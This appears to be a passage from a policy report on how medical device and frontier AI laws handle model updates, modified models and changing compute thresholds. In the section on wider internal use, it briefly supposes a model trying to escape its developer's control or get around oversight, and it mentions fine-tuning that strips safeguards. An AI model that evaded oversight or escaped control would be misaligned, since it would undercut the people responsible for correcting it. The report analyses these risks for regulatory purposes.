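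Early recalls suggest that many faults were already present in the version the FDA reviewed, and rules about updates would not prevent those faults. But early updates may have introduced some of the others, and the summary figures don't separate the two groups. The study also had little time to observe the newest devices. A device authorized in October 2024 could appear in the recall data only if it was recalled almost immediately, so the figures probably understate how many devices will eventually be recalled and overstate the share of recalls that come early.

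The study can't show whether change control plans make updates safer, because few of the devices had one. Recalls are also a poor measure of drift, because a program that misses slightly more cases each year might never prompt one. *AEGIS* argues that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture this either, because a gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event.

For most devices, researchers also lack a good baseline for measuring a decline. A study reported by HealthDay (2026) could link only 2.5 percent of 1,357 authorized AI devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start of the trial.

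### Drift through chains of clearances

A type of device can also change through a chain of 510(k) clearances. Bayesian Health's sepsis software, for instance, does a broader job than its predicate, ImmunoScore. Another company can now use Bayesian Health's software as its predicate and may not have to compare its own product with ImmunoScore. After several such steps, a device could do a task quite different from the original's, even if each step looked small.

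Almarie and colleagues identified the main predicate for 155 of the 159 AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route in 2024. These devices relied on 141 different predicates, of which 50 (35 percent) were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. The typical predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, so a chain of predicates can grow by several devices within a decade.

This is good evidence that companies often obtain clearance for AI by comparing it with conventional products, but weak evidence that the devices' tasks have drifted, because an AI device can perform the same task as a conventional one. The study mainly covered each device's immediate predicate. To measure drift, researchers would have to trace each chain of predicates back to its first product and compare the tasks at every link.

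Companies can also expand what a device does without new clearance, which Almarie and colleagues call "function creep". They cite a systematic review which found that nearly a fifth of the AI devices marketed in the United States were advertised as having abilities that their cleared indications didn't include.

The 2022 law prevents change control plans from speeding up drift between products. Suppose the FDA clears version 1 of a program and the company reaches version 4 under its plan. A competitor that uses the program as a predicate must compare its product with version 1, because the agency has not reviewed version 4 as a finished product. If the FDA later clears version 4 with a further change, competitors can use the newly cleared version instead.

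### The rules in the EU and the UK

In the EU, an update to an AI device may count as a significant change under device law or a substantial modification under the AI Act. Either can require a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law's requirements. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost and paperwork often lead manufacturers to leave the model unchanged once it is on the market. Patients then avoid the risk of a bad update but may be left with a model that no longer suits them.

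The AI Act makes an exception for changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give, and its concept of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in device law. A company could therefore satisfy one law and still need a new assessment under the other. The Commission has proposed adding change control plans to the device rules as well. Europe has little experience of either system, because the device revision is still a proposal and the Act's requirements for AI in medical devices don't apply until August 2028.

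The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, published principles for these plans in 2023. Under the principles, the planned changes should be ones that a company can clearly define and verify. The principles are guidance and do not themselves exempt an update from UK law.

Under any of these schemes, a company can get advance approval only for changes it foresees when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative AI devices. Advance approval suits a company that knows what it wants to change and what test result would show success, as with a new make of X-ray machine. It could not have covered the intensive care software's ability to predict instability, because the company discovered that ability only after retraining the model.

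## Updates after release: when a changed AI model counts as a new one

A company that changes a medical device outside its approved plan may be selling it illegally. By contrast, neither the EU nor any US state requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. An update to such a model matters legally if it obliges the developer to assess or report on the model again, or makes another company responsible for the model.

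A released model can change in at least six ways, and only the first two in the table involve more training. The EU column covers models in the AI Act's top tier. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

| Change | EU AI Act | State laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | Same model, but the developer must keep its risk assessment current | New report if the model is "substantially modified" | New report if the model counts as new; otherwise unclear |
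| Another firm fine-tunes it | The firm becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Apparently no duties unless the firm itself uses more than 10^26 operations | Apparently the same as in the states |
| The developer adds tools | May call for new tests | Unclear | New report if the feature calls for a risk assessment |
| The model uses more inference compute | May call for new tests | Probably no new duty | Probably no new duty |
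| The developer releases the weights | May call for new tests | Unclear | New report if the release calls for a risk assessment |
| The developer uses the model more widely in-house | Part of the continuing risk assessment | Large developers send summaries, normally every three months | Similar summaries, plus outside assessment of the very largest developers |

### Further training by the original developer

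Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a general-purpose model's life begins with its large pre-training run. It remains the same model whatever the developer does to it afterward, before or after release. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the compute threshold for creating a new model applies only to other companies, so no amount of extra training by the original developer makes the model a new one.

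The compute for each update counts toward the same total, so a developer cannot restart the count by renaming an update. A series of updates can therefore take a model over the EU threshold.

But the rule can also treat very different products as one model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same pre-training loss, which suggests that both came from one pre-training run. If they did, the Commission would presumably consider them a single model, even though o1 scores more than 15 points higher on the capability index.

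The rule also extends a grace period to later versions of older models. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines apply this deadline to a model's entire lifecycle. A developer could release a model in July 2025, retrain it heavily in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply. A competitor that began a new pre-training run in 2026 would have to comply from the start.

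Since further training never makes the model new, the EU depends on developers to keep their assessments current. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can do this. The code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act.

A company that signs the code agrees to run quick tests at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, inference compute or what the model can act on, such as its tools. If the tests, monitoring after release or a serious incident suggest a problem, the company must assess the model more broadly or deeply, or repeat the full risk assessment. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that still apply.

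The code can therefore cover changes that a compute threshold misses, such as giving a model a command line or letting it work on a task for days instead of minutes. But each company chooses which changes trigger a new round of testing. One might retest its model whenever the inference compute for a task doubles, and another only when it grows tenfold. Companies must justify their choices in a safety framework and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy, so the office can at least question a weak trigger.

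Signatories must also review the framework itself every 12 months after release. They must do so sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate, for example because a model has developed materially different abilities or its safeguards have become less effective.

### The one-third rule for other companies

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A company that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it, half the threshold, would have no duties as a provider.

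The European Commission expects companies to cross this threshold "only in exceptional circumstances". Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to a model's compute. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications may qualify today, but it expects more to qualify as companies use more compute to modify models.

The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed number of operations would have caught minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones. But a fraction also sets a very high threshold for modifying the largest models. If the original took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, another company could use 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP to modify it and stay below a third. That modification alone would exceed the compute threshold that the American laws set for an entire frontier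 model.

The new provider's duties also depend on the original model's tier. If the original is in the top tier, the modified model is presumed to be too, and its new provider must notify the Commission, assess the risks and reduce them. The Commission's reason is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk. For other general-purpose models, the new provider only has to document its own modification and the data it used, and apply a copyright policy to that data.

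A company often won't know how much compute training the original model took. If it can't reasonably be expected to know or estimate the figure, the guidelines use the relevant legal threshold instead. For a top-tier model, the cutoff becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The change of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would then make the company a provider, but it would not if the developer had published its figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

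The guidelines have no express rule for changes that several companies make in turn. Suppose three companies each add 5 × 10^24 FLOP to the 3 × 10^25 model, each starting from the previous company's version. Together they add 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the original compute, but no single company uses more than a third. The guidelines compare the compute "used for the modification" with that of the original model, and "modification" most naturally means each company's own change. On this reading, none of the three becomes a provider.

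It is also unclear which model is the original for the third company. If it is the version that company received, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold has risen to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Each change would then make the next one less likely to qualify.

A similar gap exists just below the top tier. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another company modifies it using a further 2 × 10^24. The guidelines count inherited compute, so the new model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so it apparently isn't a provider and has no duty to notify. The original developer's model is still at 9 × 10^24, below the threshold.

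The Commission could deal with such cases through the broader test of significant change, since the one-third figure is only indicative. It could also count all changes since the last version that a provider assessed. The third company in the chain would then need to know how much compute the first two had used, but companies that aren't providers have no duty to document it.

The more basic problem is that a small amount of training can make a large difference to risk. The startup that trains a downloaded model on data about pathogens uses 10^23 operations, less than a thousandth of the original 2 × 10^26. If the model could then guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the change would be significant, but it would not meet the indicative test.

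*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to judge whether a modified model has become a different one. The first is to measure behavior directly, by comparing the original and modified versions' abilities or their answers to individual questions. The second is to use proxies, such as the compute and data that went into the change.

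Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that an overall score hides. Two versions that each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly could still differ on as many as 40 of them. But someone has to run these tests on every modified model, including thousands of harmless ones, and decide how much difference is enough to count as a new model. The European Commission (2025) says this study and others in its series informed the guidelines, but the guidelines still adopted the compute proxy.

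Some changes made for customers remain the original developer's responsibility. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without handing over its weights. Under the guidelines, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If the Commission concludes that the developer modified it, the customized version is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer must keep assessing it.

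Lawmakers have some reason to leave smaller companies out. Ansari cites Williams and colleagues, who argue that governments should try voluntary guidance and duties on the original developers before regulating downstream developers directly. This approach works best while the original developer controls the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, it can't see who modifies them, and Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove the model's built-in safeguards.

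### When American laws require a new report

The state laws require a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois act generally follows the California and New York laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's text does not define a substantial modification. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they identify one, but smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework. A smaller developer's report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions, but only large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

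The phrase "modified version" clearly covers a model that its developer has retrained. It fits less well when a developer publishes the weights of a model that was previously available only through the developer's website, because the model itself is the same. Yet publishing the weights may increase the risk more than retraining does, since the developer can no longer monitor use or withdraw the model.

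The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as offering a new way to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding a new feature. The bill uses training compute to determine which models it covers, and requires the developer to report on a model again after such a change.

But the definition is partly circular. A change counts only if it "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk, and the bill doesn't specify which changes do. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, would have 180 days after enactment to set criteria. Until then, a developer that gives its model a web browser would have to decide for itself whether that change is significant enough to require an assessment.

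The definition may also not cover retraining, the most familiar kind of update. If a developer retrains a model to be much better at hacking but offers it through the same service with the same features, its deployment has not clearly changed. The developer would still have to report if the retrained model counts as new, but the bill doesn't define "new". The criteria could settle this by stating how much a model's abilities can change before the developer must report again.

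The bill also contains a drafting mistake. It adds the compute from any "other substantial modification" to a model's original total, but defines that term as a change in deployment, which may involve no training. The state laws use a different term, "material modifications", when they count compute.

The bill is clearer about modified models in an emergency. If the Secretary of Commerce suspends a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the order also covers versions made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging it, unless the order says otherwise. It covers models later trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs too, which would include many distilled models. This prevents a developer from avoiding an order by making a small change to the suspended model or training a replacement on its outputs.

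Even so, the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. A stranger who had already downloaded the weights could apparently keep modifying them.

### Wider use inside the company

A developer can increase the risk from a model without changing the model or offering it to anyone new. It might first let 50 researchers ask the model questions, then have thousands of copies write code and run experiments with access to the company's own systems. A model that tried to escape its developer's control would have far more opportunity under the second arrangement.

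In Illinois, this expansion doesn't trigger a transparency report, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Instead, large developers must describe in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

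Read literally, "any assessment" could allow a developer that made no assessment that quarter to send nothing. The FRONTIER Act is firmer and requires a summary of "an assessment" every three months, unless the developer and the Under Secretary agree on another schedule. Neither text requires a new assessment when internal use grows by a particular amount. A developer could expand internal use from 50 users to thousands of autonomous copies in the first week of a quarter and report the change almost three months later.

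Smaller frontier developers don't have to send these summaries. If one of them kept its model entirely in-house, it would not have to publish a transparency report either, so the state might learn of the model only after a serious incident.

In the EU, developers must keep assessing a released model throughout its lifecycle, which includes internal use. The guidelines also cover models that never reach the market if they are essential to a service or affect people's rights, but don't address whether using a model to design its successor qualifies. Ansari cites Pistillo's conclusion that the Act applies to internal use with only narrow exceptions, but considers the practical rules undeveloped.

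### Whether a change control plan could work for general models

The EU AI Act contains something like the FDA's change control plans, but only for high-risk systems such as hiring software. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first conformity assessment. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned at that assessment. Companies have no experience with either exemption because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027.

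CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) shows how much would depend on the first assessment. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the series support or input. In the paper's main example, a retailer buys software assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to consider existing employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. These changes would probably be a substantial modification if nobody had anticipated them.

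Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the software each year on recent applications, which could shift its accuracy for different demographic groups. It might lower the score applicants need to reach the shortlist, which changes the risk without changing any code or training data. The vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the software with a newer version. That replacement could be a substantial modification of the hiring software even if the model's developer considers the new version the same model.

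CERRE points out that a vendor can choose how broad to make the initial assessment. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but leaves more room for later changes. If the vendor saves money by choosing a narrow one, the retailer may have to arrange a new assessment.

CERRE also notes that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment to serve as a baseline. A chatbot has no declared purpose, so nobody can say whether a change falls within it. The problem grows when a developer adds the ability to plan and use tools. An agent connected to a company's records might begin ranking job applicants while carrying out a broader instruction, even though no one deployed it for hiring.

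For dangerous abilities, however, a plan could use test results as its baseline. Suppose a developer has assessed a model thoroughly and expects to update it every month. A regulator or outside auditor could approve routine changes in advance, such as adding a language or compressing the model to reduce running costs. After each change, the developer would repeat a fixed set of tests. It could release the update without another full assessment if the model's scores on hacking and biological weapons tests had not risen by more than an agreed margin and the model refused dangerous requests as reliably as before.

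This would save effort on minor updates and give the public a clearer standard than "substantially modified". It would also replace a decision that developers now make largely by themselves. A state safety framework is already a little like a change control plan because the developer says in advance which changes need a new report, but no regulator has to approve the developer's criteria.

The main objection is that developers don't foresee many of a general model's new abilities. Even the software that monitored intensive care patients, which had only one task, gained an ability nobody had planned. A general model has thousands of tasks, and further training on one may improve its performance on others. Fixed tests can't detect an ability nobody thought to test for, and recent forecasts of new abilities have been poor.

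The objection is convincing for large updates but weaker for small ones. A plan could expire automatically if the model improved by more than a set amount across a broad range of general tests, because a large overall gain makes an unnoticed dangerous ability more likely. The plan could also exclude new tools, the release of weights and further reinforcement learning on coding, which would each need their own assessment. The developer would then have advance approval only for routine maintenance, which may make up most of its updates but a small part of the risk.

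A plan can also fail if it considers each product in isolation. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and other programs use that estimate to suggest how much anesthetic to give and when to raise an alarm after the operation. The first program's vendor updates it under an approved plan, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm was designed around the old estimates, so it may now work less well even though it hasn't changed. A general-purpose model can have thousands of products built on it, so its developer would need at least to warn the makers of those products before an update and let them keep using the old version while they test the new one.

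### Proposals for regular reassessment

Regular reassessment removes the need to decide whether an update is substantial. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federally licensed verifier would report on each very large frontier developer at least every six months. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or a substantial modification.

AI capabilities can change substantially within six months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. By early December, the UK AI Security Institute had reported that two later models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, could both take over its simulated Zero Energy network, which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to take over. A verifier that relied only on a six-month schedule, reporting in July and then in January, could have missed this change.

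The bill therefore also requires reports between the scheduled ones. The verifier must report within seven days of concluding that new information, emerging abilities or material changes to a model mean its earlier finding of adequate safety no longer holds. The developer then has seven days to respond, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether the response is adequate. The requirement also covers changes in the outside world, such as a new way of getting past a model's safeguards. Because the first deadline runs from the verifier's conclusion, the speed of the process depends on how closely the verifier watches the developer.

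Monitoring after release can provide some of the necessary information. Ansari reports that Pistillo and colleagues defend compute thresholds but want regulators to combine them with capability tests and monitoring of products in use. Ansari compares such monitoring to systems that track drug side effects and aviation safety problems. Monitoring works best when people use a model through a commercial service, where the provider can keep records, and is much less effective when they run a downloaded copy on their own machines.

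A law could also require reassessment after a set gain in ability, which would track risk more closely than a fixed schedule would, but choosing the test is difficult. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average score on Irregular's network attack challenges rose by only 6 percentage points, while the success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero to 100 percent of completed runs. The second result would have triggered a rule requiring reassessment after a 10-point gain, but the first would not. Regulators would need to keep adding harder tests as models learned to pass the old ones, and keep a fixed schedule for changes that the tests missed.

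## Who may move the line, how fast and in which direction

Reassessing a model shows whether it has become more dangerous, but doesn't change which models the law covers. When the threshold goes out of date, someone has to move it. Medical device regulators have moved products between risk classes for decades, and their record gives some idea of how long reclassification takes and what prompts it.

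### How the FDA moves a device to another class

The FDA can reclassify a type of device if new information shows that it belongs in a different class. The agency can start the process itself, or a manufacturer can petition for it. To move a type from class III to class II, the FDA must find that special controls, added to the general ones, would give reasonable assurance that such devices are safe and effective. To move a type to a higher class, it must find that the existing controls don't give that assurance.

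The FDA must rely on valid scientific evidence that is publicly available. Much of the best evidence about class III devices is in confidential applications for premarket approval, and the agency cannot use some of that data until six years after it approves the application. It publishes a proposal, takes comments and then issues a final decision. In some cases it must also consult a panel of outside experts.

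Medical device data systems were an easy case. They transfer, store, convert or display readings from other devices, such as by copying a ventilator's readings into a patient's record, but they don't analyze the readings or control the ventilator. They were in class III only because that is the default for a new type of device. The FDA proposed moving them to class I in February 2008 and moved them in February 2011, reasoning that the general controls, especially the rules on manufacturing quality, were enough. In 2015 it stopped enforcing even those controls, and in December 2016 Congress removed this kind of software from the definition of a device.

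Class III was more justified for software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, because a radiologist who relies on it may overlook a tumor it fails to mark. The FDA approved the first such product, for mammograms, in 1998. In June 2018 it proposed moving four kinds to class II: software for detecting breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on chest X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays. The change took effect on January 22, 2020. By then the agency had two decades of experience with what could go wrong and which tests would reveal it. The special controls still require a maker to show that people read the images better with the software than without it, but later products can use the shorter 510(k) route.

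On January 15, 2021, in the last week of President Trump's first term, the US health department proposed permanently exempting 84 types of device from 510(k) review, including several kinds of AI software that analyze medical images. Most of these devices would have stayed in class II, but companies could have sold them without first submitting any evidence. The department based the proposal on the small number of injuries and deaths in the FDA's adverse event database. Three months later, under President Biden, the department and the FDA withdrew the proposal because it lacked adequate scientific support. A lack of reports is especially weak evidence that imaging software is safe, since a radiologist who misses a tumor may never learn that the software missed it too.

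### Moves to a higher class

The FDA has also moved devices into stricter classes, usually after many patients were hurt. In January 2016 it moved surgical mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina from class II to class III, after thousands of reports of complications. In October 2021 it moved surgical staplers for internal use from class I to class II. The agency had counted more than 41,000 reports about staplers and staples over about seven years, including 366 deaths.

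The EU used legislation to move much medical software into a higher risk class. It adopted the change, Rule 11, in April 2017 to apply from May 2020, then postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. Software already on sale in class I could stay on the market without a notified body's certificate until May 2024. In March 2023, because there were too few notified bodies to handle the work, legislators extended this period to the end of 2028.

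| Change | Direction | Start | Completion | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device data systems, US | III to I | Proposed February 2008 | February 2011 | 3 years |
| Image-analysis software, US | III to II | Proposed June 2018 | January 2020 | About 20 months |
| Mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, US | II to III | Proposed May 2014 | January 2016 | About 20 months |
| Surgical staplers for internal use, US | I to II | Proposed April 2019 | October 2021 | About 2.5 years |
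| Much medical software, EU | I to IIa or above | Adopted April 2017 | End of 2028 for older products | More than 11 years |

The European extension applies only if the maker does not significantly change the product's design or intended purpose, so a company that wants to keep its software in the old class has a reason not to improve it. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 could move some software back to class I before the last deadline for moving up. An AI law that requires outside audits could face the same shortage of qualified assessors.

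Both American software cases in the table moved down, while the upward moves involved physical products. Five cases are too few to show that downward moves are more common overall, but there are reasons to expect them to be more common for software. A new type that starts in class III can only move down. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to petition for a lower class, while patients who might benefit from a higher one are rarely organized enough to ask for it.

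The upward moves are a poor model for laws against catastrophic risk. The FDA could wait for reports about staplers because each failure harmed one patient. A frontier AI law is meant to prevent even one catastrophe, so its regulator would need to act on test results and near misses.

Regulators can move a boundary much faster through guidance, as the FDA did in January 2026 for software that advises clinicians. Guidance is quick because the regulator is only stating how it will read or enforce the law. A court can reject that reading, and the next official can withdraw the guidance.

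### The supercomputer controls of the 1990s

The United States has regulated computing by counting operations before. In the 1990s, its export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second (MTOPS). As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts, ordinary commercial computers soon made the original threshold obsolete, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers.

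For civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, the limit rose about 27-fold, from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in January 2002. Congress slowed the process in 1997 by requiring the president to report each increase and then wait 180 days. It cut the wait to 60 days in 2000.

Raising the limit couldn't fix the measure, because MTOPS described a single machine and buyers could link many smaller computers that were each below the limit. The Commerce Department replaced the measure in 2006. *Legal Considerations* describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years before that.

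A training-compute threshold can become outdated in two ways. Ordinary models may come to exceed it, which an official can fix by raising the threshold. Distillation and heavier use of inference compute can also make models more capable without pushing their training compute over the threshold. A new number doesn't address this, so the official would need the power to change what the law counts.

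### Powers to change the AI thresholds

Few people defend keeping the current numbers forever. In its comments on a draft of California's working group report, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) compared thresholds to speed limits, which governments set even though choosing 65 miles per hour over 66 is somewhat arbitrary. It agreed with the working group that the threshold values and related criteria would probably need updating. The laws differ in who can make those updates.

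| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | No fixed schedule; three months for objections, extendable by three |
| California SB 53 | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | First recommendations due by January 1, 2027, then yearly |
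| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only | Review at least every two years; at least 180 days before a change takes effect |

The EU gives its regulator the broadest power. Article 51(3) of the AI Act allows the Commission to amend the compute threshold through a delegated act, which can change limited parts of a law without a new vote to pass the change. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, so it could give test results more weight as compute becomes less informative. If it accepted Erben and colleagues' advice to raise the threshold to 10^26, the change could take effect within months.

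The Commission does not appear to have used this power, which suggests that regulators won't always use the flexibility they are given. The threshold was still 10^25 in early December 2026, although that advice dates from 2025. The Commission may be reluctant to release models from supervision just as enforcement begins.

Maldonado contrasts the EU's power to amend thresholds with California's SB 53, which requires only a yearly reassessment. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it cannot change them itself. It must consider whether a company could tell before training that the law would cover it, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders could check it. These criteria favor measures such as compute and revenue over tests for dangerous capabilities.

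Only a new statute can put the department's advice into effect. If the legislature accepted the first recommendations and passed a bill in 2027, the change would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have made the change itself.

### Why a power only to raise thresholds is not enough

Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary should aim for each threshold to cover the models and developers "whose activities present catastrophic risk" and leave out the rest. The Under Secretary must consider improvements in algorithms and hardware, changes in training costs, inflation, and the likely effect on the companies concerned, but may only raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending.

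This power can't achieve the bill's goal if better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train dangerous models. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a dangerous ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about a ninth of that in two years. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold by then and would have good reason to lower it to about 10^25, but could only leave it at 10^26 or raise it.

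Raising the threshold could also exempt dangerous models that the law already covers. By 2028 there may be dozens of harmless models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary might raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26 to spare their developers the paperwork. That would also exempt a dangerous model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The Commission could designate such a model individually under the EU Act, but the FRONTIER Act has no equivalent for models below its threshold.

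The states couldn't fill the gap, because the bill would override their frontier AI laws, so Congress would have to pass another statute. A power to move the line in only one direction makes more sense in a law that leaves the states free to act.

The limit is defensible because a startup can plan around a threshold that will never fall, and an ambitious official can't use the power to extend the law to companies that Congress chose to leave out. The revenue and spending thresholds may also need to rise just to keep up with inflation. But Congress could get much of this protection by allowing reductions and requiring stronger evidence for them, such as test results showing that models below the current threshold have a dangerous ability.

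Even raising the thresholds could be slow. If Congress enacted the bill in January 2027, the first review might come as late as January 2029. If the rulemaking then took a year, the 180-day wait would push the change to mid-2030, three and a half years after enactment. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be about 280 times as large by then. The Under Secretary could review the thresholds sooner, but the bill doesn't require it.

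The bill also has a drafting error in the section that grants this power. It refers to the compute threshold "in subsection (l) of section 2", but the definitions in section 2 are numbered paragraphs, and the one for frontier models is paragraph 12. L is the twelfth letter, so a court could probably work out what Congress meant, but a company could still cite the error when challenging a new threshold.

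### What US agencies can do after Loper Bright

For 40 years, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide for themselves what a statute means, and the agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

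*Legal Considerations* illustrates the difference with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for a "small electric motor", which the statute defined only loosely. In 2010 the department decided that the term covered motors from a quarter of a horsepower to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court ruled for the department because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. Today the court would choose the better of the two readings, and the department would be less likely to win.

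A frontier AI law could produce the same kind of dispute. If a federal statute copied the performance test from the May 2024 draft of SB 1047, an agency might announce that 2 × 10^25 operations were enough to meet it in 2027. Unless the statute told the agency to set that figure, a developer could argue that the agency had no authority to do so. *Legal Considerations* adds that agencies may regulate more cautiously to avoid such lawsuits.

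In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule treating tests that laboratories design and run themselves as medical devices. A federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025, citing *Loper Bright*, because it concluded that the definition of a device did not cover these testing services. The FDA's power to reclassify devices is less open to such challenges because Congress granted it expressly. Its readings of the four criteria for clinical software are easier to challenge because the statute doesn't define "recommendation".

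Congress can avoid most of this trouble by stating in the law that an agency may define a term and update the definition. The FRONTIER Act does this for its thresholds and for what counts as a substantial modification. But an express power covers only what it mentions. The Under Secretary could raise the number of operations but apparently couldn't add a test of hacking ability or count inference compute, even if those became important.

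Giving an agency very broad power to move the line carries legal risks. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't hand its lawmaking power to an agency, though for now it need only supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch has proposed a stricter rule under which Congress would make the relevant policy decisions and agencies would fill in the details. The newer major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in 2022, requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political significance.

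Under these doctrines, a power is easier to defend if the statute states its purpose and lists factors to consider, as the FRONTIER Act already does. The same purpose and factors could guide a decision to lower a threshold, so current nondelegation law does not seem to be a reason to allow only increases. A power to redefine frontier AI however an agency saw fit would be harder to defend, especially if the Supreme Court adopted Gorsuch's rule.

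The usual procedure for federal rules also takes time. An agency must publish a proposal, invite comments, answer them, publish the final rule and generally wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. *Legal Considerations* puts the time from proposal to final rule at several months to several years. White House review of economically significant rules typically adds several more months.

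Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause. In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the comment period or set a deadline for the final rule. For its thresholds, the FRONTIER Act requires the ordinary rulemaking procedure, with no shortened comment period or deadline, and adds a wait of at least 180 days. An agency probably couldn't waive that wait by invoking the general good-cause exception.

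### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, critics attacked a draft federal bill from Anthropic for covering too many companies and for being too hard to strengthen. Politico published the confidential draft on October 16, after the company had circulated it in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who described the draft as a translation of the company's policy framework into legislative language.

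David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, made his objection about startups the next day. The threshold of 10^25 FLOP that 24/7 Wall St. reported appears in the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. To meet the framework's test, a developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

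A startup with a model trained on 2 × 10^25 operations, $80 million in yearly AI revenue and $300 million in research spending would therefore be exempt. If the draft keeps both halves of the test, as Cimino's description suggests, Sacks's objection is weak for startups that stay small but stronger for successful companies well behind the frontier. As the AI industry grows, more of these companies will earn $500 million a year, and models above 10^25 operations will become cheaper to train.

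The framework's test would also cover different companies from the FRONTIER Act's. It would cover the technology company from the earlier comparison, which the FRONTIER Act leaves out because the company's largest model took 8 × 10^25 operations. But it would exempt the lab with $60 million in revenue, which is a large developer under the FRONTIER Act, because the lab spends only about $670 million a year on AI.

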